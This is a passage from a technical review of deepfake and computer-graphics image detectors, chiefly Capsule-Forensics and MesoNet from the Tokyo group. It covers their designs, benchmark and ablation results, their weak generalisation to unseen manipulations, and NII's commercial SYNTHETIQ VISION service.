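To address this, Chen and colleagues train the network on two altered versions of each picture. They make the first by changing the blur, brightness or contrast. For the second, they use a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. They keep the strengths but blend the positions, which carry most of the recognisable content, with those of another picture from the same class. The network has to learn similar descriptions of both versions, but different descriptions of rendered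 images and photographs. They report higher accuracy than earlier detectors on unseen datasets and on processed images.

Most recent testing concerns AI-generated images alone, and the results outside the laboratory are poor. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, ran 16 published methods on 12 datasets without retraining them. The best method was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%. Li et al. (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-World Evaluation*, tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models (which process both pictures and text) under realistic conditions and also found clear limits.

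The weakness that the 360p test exposed in 2018 is still common. According to *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), detectors that look for pixel-level traces often perform near chance on compressed or resized images, while detectors built on vision-language models hold up better. But in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), one such vision-language detector, UnivFD, failed almost completely on images from some newer generators.

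None of these tests gives a current accuracy figure for photorealistic rendered graphics from unfamiliar sources. Even the *WildAIGC-Bench* benchmark, published in October 2026 with 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 photographs, has no separate class for them.

A detector of AI-generated images is not a substitute for one that separates computer graphics from photographs, because it only distinguishes images made by AI from all others. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* also describes a test of three detectors on 1,000 cartoons, drawn by hand or with a computer. They correctly classified between 97.4% and 99.5% of the cartoons as not AI-generated. Cartoons are much easier to tell from photographs than good renderings are, but a detector that treated renderings the same way would put a game screenshot in the same class as a photograph.

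## What passed into the deepfake detectors

The Tokyo group released two deepfake detectors, Capsule-Forensics and MesoNet, by the end of 2018. Both share authors with the earlier graphics detectors, but only Capsule-Forensics has parts that its authors trace to that work.

### What Capsule-Forensics reused

Nguyen and colleagues wanted one design that could detect many kinds of forgery: swapped faces, altered expressions, fully rendered images, and replay attacks, in which someone holds a printed photo or a screen up to a face-recognition camera. They write that they took the pretrained VGG-19 layers and statistical pooling from the modular network. The pooling predates the modular network, and in their 2019 follow-up they also cite the 2017 network for it.

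In Capsule-Forensics, the group took one output from VGG-19 instead of the modular network's three, to keep the input to the rest of the network small. That output comes from the third ordinary pooling layer, after the ReLU step, so it lacks the negative values that the modular network had kept.

Three "primary capsules" replace the modular network's transformers. Each is a small CNN with statistical pooling in the middle, followed by a few layers that turn the means and variances into a short vector. All three have the same design and receive the same VGG-19 output, but they start training from different random weights, so they learn to respond to somewhat different features.

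For a video, the program finds the face in each frame, scales it to 128 by 128 pixels, classifies each frame separately and averages the probabilities. The modular network had treated the patches of an image in much the same way.

### Routing by agreement

Capsule networks come from computer vision. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed them in 2011 to represent how the parts of an object fit together, and a 2017 method called dynamic routing made them practical. Capsule-Forensics uses this method to combine its three primary capsules into two output capsules, "real" and "fake", each of which is a vector of four numbers. In the version that Nguyen gives in the thesis, it works like this:

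1. The network multiplies each primary capsule's vector by learned matrices. This gives one prediction of the "real" vector and one of the "fake" vector.
2. For each output vector, it gives the three predictions equal weight and adds them up to get a vector s.
3. It shortens s to a length below 1 without changing its direction: v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖).
4. It multiplies each prediction by v, element by element, and adds the products to that prediction's scores. Predictions that agree with v score higher.
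5. It converts the scores into new weights with a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Then it repeats the sum and the shortening.

The group used two rounds. For example, suppose we look at only one of the four elements of the "fake" vector, and three capsules predict 2, 2 and −1 for it. With equal weights the sum is 1, which shortens to 0.5. The scores are then 1, 1 and −0.5, and the new weights are about 45%, 45% and 10%, so the capsule that disagreed drops from a third of the weight to a tenth. The second sum is 1.70, which shortens to 0.74.

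To get a probability, the network compares the "real" and "fake" vectors element by element, again with a softmax, and averages the four results.

Nguyen shows a forged face that one capsule missed but the whole network caught because the other two agreed. This works only when most of the capsules are right. They all depend on the same VGG-19 features and training images, so their mistakes may not be independent. The same was true of the mistakes on neighbouring patches in 2017.

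### MesoNet

For the other detector, *MesoNet*, Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) started instead from the problem of video compression. Compression destroys most of the fine noise that image forensics relies on, while people are poor at judging whether a face as a whole is fake. They therefore aimed for a level of detail in between, which they called mesoscopic.

Their basic network, Meso-4, has four layers of filters, each followed by ordinary pooling, and ends with a small classifier. It has 27,977 trainable weights, about a hundredth of the 2.8 million in Capsule-Forensics. A variant called MesoInception-4 replaces the first two layers with modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side.

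No public collection of deepfakes existed, so Afchar and colleagues gathered 175 forged videos from the internet and extracted the faces. MesoInception-4 classified 91.7% of single frames correctly, and 98.4% of videos when the program averaged its predictions over the frames. They point out that there is no theoretical reason for averaging to help, since frames of the same video are strongly correlated. They think it helped because most frames in a typical video are clear and stable, and outweigh the blurred ones.

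The networks seem to have detected fakes by their blur. The deepfake software of the time compressed each face into about a thousand numbers and rebuilt it from them, which lost fine detail. When Afchar and colleagues examined what their networks responded to, they found that sharp eyes and mouths indicated a real face, while a smooth face against a detailed background indicated a fake.

MesoNet took little from the graphics detectors. Afchar and colleagues cite Rahmouni and colleagues' 2017 network once, among examples showing that deep learning works in forensics, and say they based their own design on well-known image classification networks. MesoNet has no statistical pooling or pretrained VGG-19 layers, and it uses all three colour channels where the 2017 network used only green. Both networks are shallow, but Rahmouni and colleagues chose a shallow design to capture fine detail, which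 Afchar and colleagues expected compression to destroy. The connection between the two networks is that Nozick, Yamagishi and Echizen co-authored both papers.

### The networks on faces and video

Nguyen and colleagues compared most of these networks on the MesoNet face swaps, on Face2Face videos at several compression levels, and on the original game benchmark. In the table, "with noise" means they added random noise to the routing matrices during training to reduce overfitting. XceptionNet is a much larger CNN that other researchers had adapted to detect forged faces.

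| Network | Face-swap frames | Face2Face, uncompressed | Face2Face, strongly compressed | Game benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | – | 98.60% | 61.50% | 99.30% |
| Modular network | 92.36% | 98.80% | 76.40% | 99.86% |
| Capsule-Forensics with noise | 95.93% | 99.37% | 81.00% | 100% |
| Meso-4 | 89.10% | 94.60% | 83.20% | – |
| MesoInception-4 | 91.70% | 96.80% | 81.30% | – |
| XceptionNet | – | 99.93% | 87.81% | – |

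The modular network was designed to detect computer graphics, but it did surprisingly well on face swaps, slightly better than MesoInception-4, which was built for that task. Capsule-Forensics then reduced the modular network's error rate from 7.64% to 4.07%. On whole videos, Capsule-Forensics with noise scored 99.23%, which would fit 129 correct out of 130, so its lead over MesoInception-4's 98.4% is probably only one video.

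The perfect score on the game benchmark is also an improvement of one image out of 720. The modular network had already made no errors on the standard test collection for replay attacks, so no improvement was possible there.

The column for strong compression is the most useful. All of the networks did well on uncompressed video, but with strong compression the 2017 network fell to 61.50%, not far above guessing. The 360p test had already shown how much it depended on fine detail. The modular network scored 15 points higher, and Capsule-Forensics almost five points higher still. The tiny Meso-4 did better than both, even though Afchar and colleagues had trained it on only 300 of the available videos. They were apparently right that a detector for compressed video should not depend on the finest traces. Size and good pretraining also helped, since XceptionNet beat all the Tokyo networks.

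### Which parts did the work

In the thesis, Nguyen replaced the parts of Capsule-Forensics one at a time and tested the results on FaceForensics++, a collection of real videos and versions altered by three methods, at three levels of compression. Its test set has three fakes for every real image, so a detector that always answered "fake" would be 75% accurate. Nguyen therefore also gives the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of real images wrongly flagged and the share of fakes missed. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

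| Light version, three capsules | Accuracy | Half total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 88.57% | 15.35% |
| Small CNN trained from scratch instead of VGG-19 | 83.36% | 25.42% |
| No statistical pooling | 83.51% | 15.78% |
| Ordinary merging of features instead of routing | 86.26% | 15.15% |

The pretrained VGG-19 layers clearly mattered most. Without them, the error rate rose by ten points.

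The result for statistical pooling is less clear. Removing it lowered accuracy by five points, and Nguyen concludes that it contributes to the network's superiority, but the half total error rate barely changed. Because the test set contains so many fakes, part of the accuracy gain could come from classifying more inputs as fake rather than from distinguishing the classes better. In the larger version, with ten capsules and 300-pixel images, pooling likewise raised accuracy from 87.70% to 92.00% but lowered the half total error rate only from 11.65% to 10.64%. Nguyen also had to change the layers after the pooling to make the comparison possible, so the test does not isolate the effect of the mean and variance.

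Statistical pooling reduces the network from 6.7 million weights to 1.6 million, not counting those in VGG-19.

Routing, the new part of Capsule-Forensics, has the weakest support. In the larger version, it added 0.18 points of accuracy and lowered the error rate by 0.87 points. In the light version, it added 2.3 points of accuracy but slightly raised the error rate. Much of Capsule-Forensics' performance therefore came from parts already in the modular network.

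### Manipulations absent from training

None of this solved the problem of generalising to new kinds of manipulation. Nguyen trained the detectors on three kinds and tested them on a fourth, Neural Textures, which combines conventional graphics with learned components. This test set contains only fakes, so accuracy is the share of fakes the detectors caught.

Capsule-Forensics with VGG-19 caught 24.33% of the fakes, compared with 26.79% for XceptionNet and 31.55% for EfficientNet-B4, another large CNN. Random guessing would have caught half. Replacing routing with ordinary merging raised the VGG-19 version's rate to 28.81%. With ResNet-50, a different pretrained network, Capsule-Forensics caught 37.93% using routing but only 24.00% using ordinary merging.

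Nguyen also tested the detectors on a collection of deepfakes from Google. About 96% of the images are fake, so the accuracy figures, which range from 44.51% to 78.74%, are close to meaningless. The half total error rates were between 34% and 42% for all detectors, and 40.29% for Capsule-Forensics with VGG-19. Nguyen describes the performance on unseen attacks as limited but still concludes that Capsule-Forensics detects deepfakes better than CNNs do. These figures do not support that conclusion for unseen manipulations.

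Faces made entirely by generative adversarial networks were much easier to detect. After training on images from several such generators, Capsule-Forensics scored 99.33% on a test set that included at least one new generator, StyleGAN2. The other two detectors in the test scored about as well. The generators belonged to the same broad family, so the result is little evidence of how well the detectors would work on images from the diffusion models that followed.

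### From research to a service

In September 2021 NII announced a program that checks videos of faces for AI manipulation, now called SYNTHETIQ VISION. A customer uploads a video and downloads a copy marked with the verdict, without needing expertise in deep learning. NII's launch notice, *AIにより生成されたフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム SYNTHETIQ* (2021), cites three papers as the research behind the program: MesoNet, Capsule-Forensics, and a 2019 network by Nguyen, Fuming Fang, Yamagishi and Echizen that also marks the altered part of a face.

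That last network produces its map directly, which avoids the slow patch-by-patch method of the splicing experiments. Its design builds on work by Davide Cozzolino and colleagues, not on the modular network. It too had trouble with new manipulations. After training on Face2Face, it classified 92.77% of Face2Face images correctly, but only 52.32% of images from a deepfake method it had not trained on.

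NII does not specify in the notice which model the service runs. If it is Capsule-Forensics, VGG-19 features and statistical pooling from the graphics detectors went into a commercial product. If it is either of the other two models, the developers drew on their experience with the graphics detectors but reused none of the components.

The first announced customer was CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company that makes official 3D doubles of celebrities for advertisements and events. CyberAgent has used the program since 2023 to find deepfakes of these celebrities, according to *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025) by JST, which funded the research. A detector of computer graphics would not work for this job, because the authorised doubles are also computer graphics.

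In May 2023, NII (2023) invited companies to apply to run the licensing business. Echizen (2024) listed the paid licences in a November 2024 talk, *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線*. Besides CyberAgent, the licensees include a Japanese company that checks customers' identities online and several others that Echizen did not name.

NII has published little on accuracy. A poster by Yasuda, Furuhashi and colleagues, *ディープフェイク検知システム SYNTHETIQ VISION*, reports over 90% accuracy, for images of faces only, on the institute's own evaluation data. Without knowing what is in that data, a customer can't tell how well the program would work on images from a new generator.

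JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that lets the service also detect fake pictures of floods, fires and collapsed buildings, one of the uses the group had in mind in 2015. The program is also part of a platform against disinformation that Fujitsu and other organisations have been building since 2024. JStories calls the program open source and free to use, which seems to conflict with the paid licences in Echizen's talk. The confusion may come from the research code for MesoNet and Capsule-Forensics, which is public.

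### Newer networks and newer comparisons

The group has since moved to vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. *Generation and detection of fake media*, Echizen's project report for the 2024 fiscal year, describes tests of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without human labels. On more than ten large deepfake collections, a version with 300 million weights reached 96% accuracy, compared with 93% for another model, EVA-CLIP.

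Echizen presents this as a win for transformers over conventional CNNs. But the EVA-CLIP model in the test is itself a vision transformer, so the result is better evidence about how the two models were pretrained than about their architecture. The report also gives no separate score for manipulations absent from training, on which the earlier detectors failed.

In this project, the group tried two ways of adapting DINOv2. The first was to freeze the whole network and use the outputs of several layers as features, which is essentially what the modular network had done with VGG-19. The second, which worked better, was to retrain the last few blocks of the transformer on deepfakes. So the group still starts from a general-purpose network trained by others, but now retrains part of it.

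MesoNet and Capsule-Forensics are still used mainly as points of comparison. In *Effectiveness of Capsule Networks in Detecting Deepfakes Instead of Traditional CNNs*, Weerawardana and Fernando (2026) use MesoNet as one of five baselines and build their own detectors on the Capsule-Forensics design. They quote earlier results from Tolosana and colleagues, in which Capsule-Forensics had an AUC of 99.52% on FaceForensics++ but 82.46% on Celeb-DF, a different collection of face swaps. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real image.

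Weerawardana and Fernando object to statistical pooling because it discards the positions that capsule networks were supposed to preserve. The objection is fair in principle, but Nguyen's tests showed no benefit from removing the pooling. The group attributes this to its capsules detecting abnormal textures rather than how the parts of a face fit together.

Their replacements use between 1,568 and 7,200 primary capsules instead of three to ten. They report AUCs above 98% and take this as evidence that capsule networks beat CNNs. However, they trained the capsule networks on deepfake videos and fine-tuned the CNNs on a collection of still faces, so the training data could account for the difference in performance.

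### Echizen on the limits of detection

In the 2024 talk, Echizen argued that automatic detection is necessary because people cannot check everything by hand, but said that many of the models, data collections and benchmarks researchers propose do not reflect real conditions. The group's own work supports this. In 2017 it used images from five video games, and its detectors later did much better on existing deepfake collections than on anything new. Echizen wanted companies to help develop and test detectors, and platforms to give researchers data.

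Detectors also need fresh data and further training because new ways of making fakes appear constantly. Extending a detector to new methods without losing accuracy on the old ones takes substantial resources. Echizen questioned whether any detector could handle such variety reliably. According to a project document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, existing tools cannot cope with deepfakes from the latest generators.

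Echizen put some hope in watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made, but warned that they have problems of their own. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) later presented watermarks that change predictably when someone edits the image, so an investigator can work out what was changed. Someone must insert the watermark beforehand, which a forger has no reason to do.

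Echizen's last concern was openness. The public has good reason to want to know how a detector produces its results, but publishing its training data and benchmarks could help forgers evade it. The group has mostly chosen to publish so far, and in the same talk Echizen pointed to a project website where the group releases its papers, programs and data.
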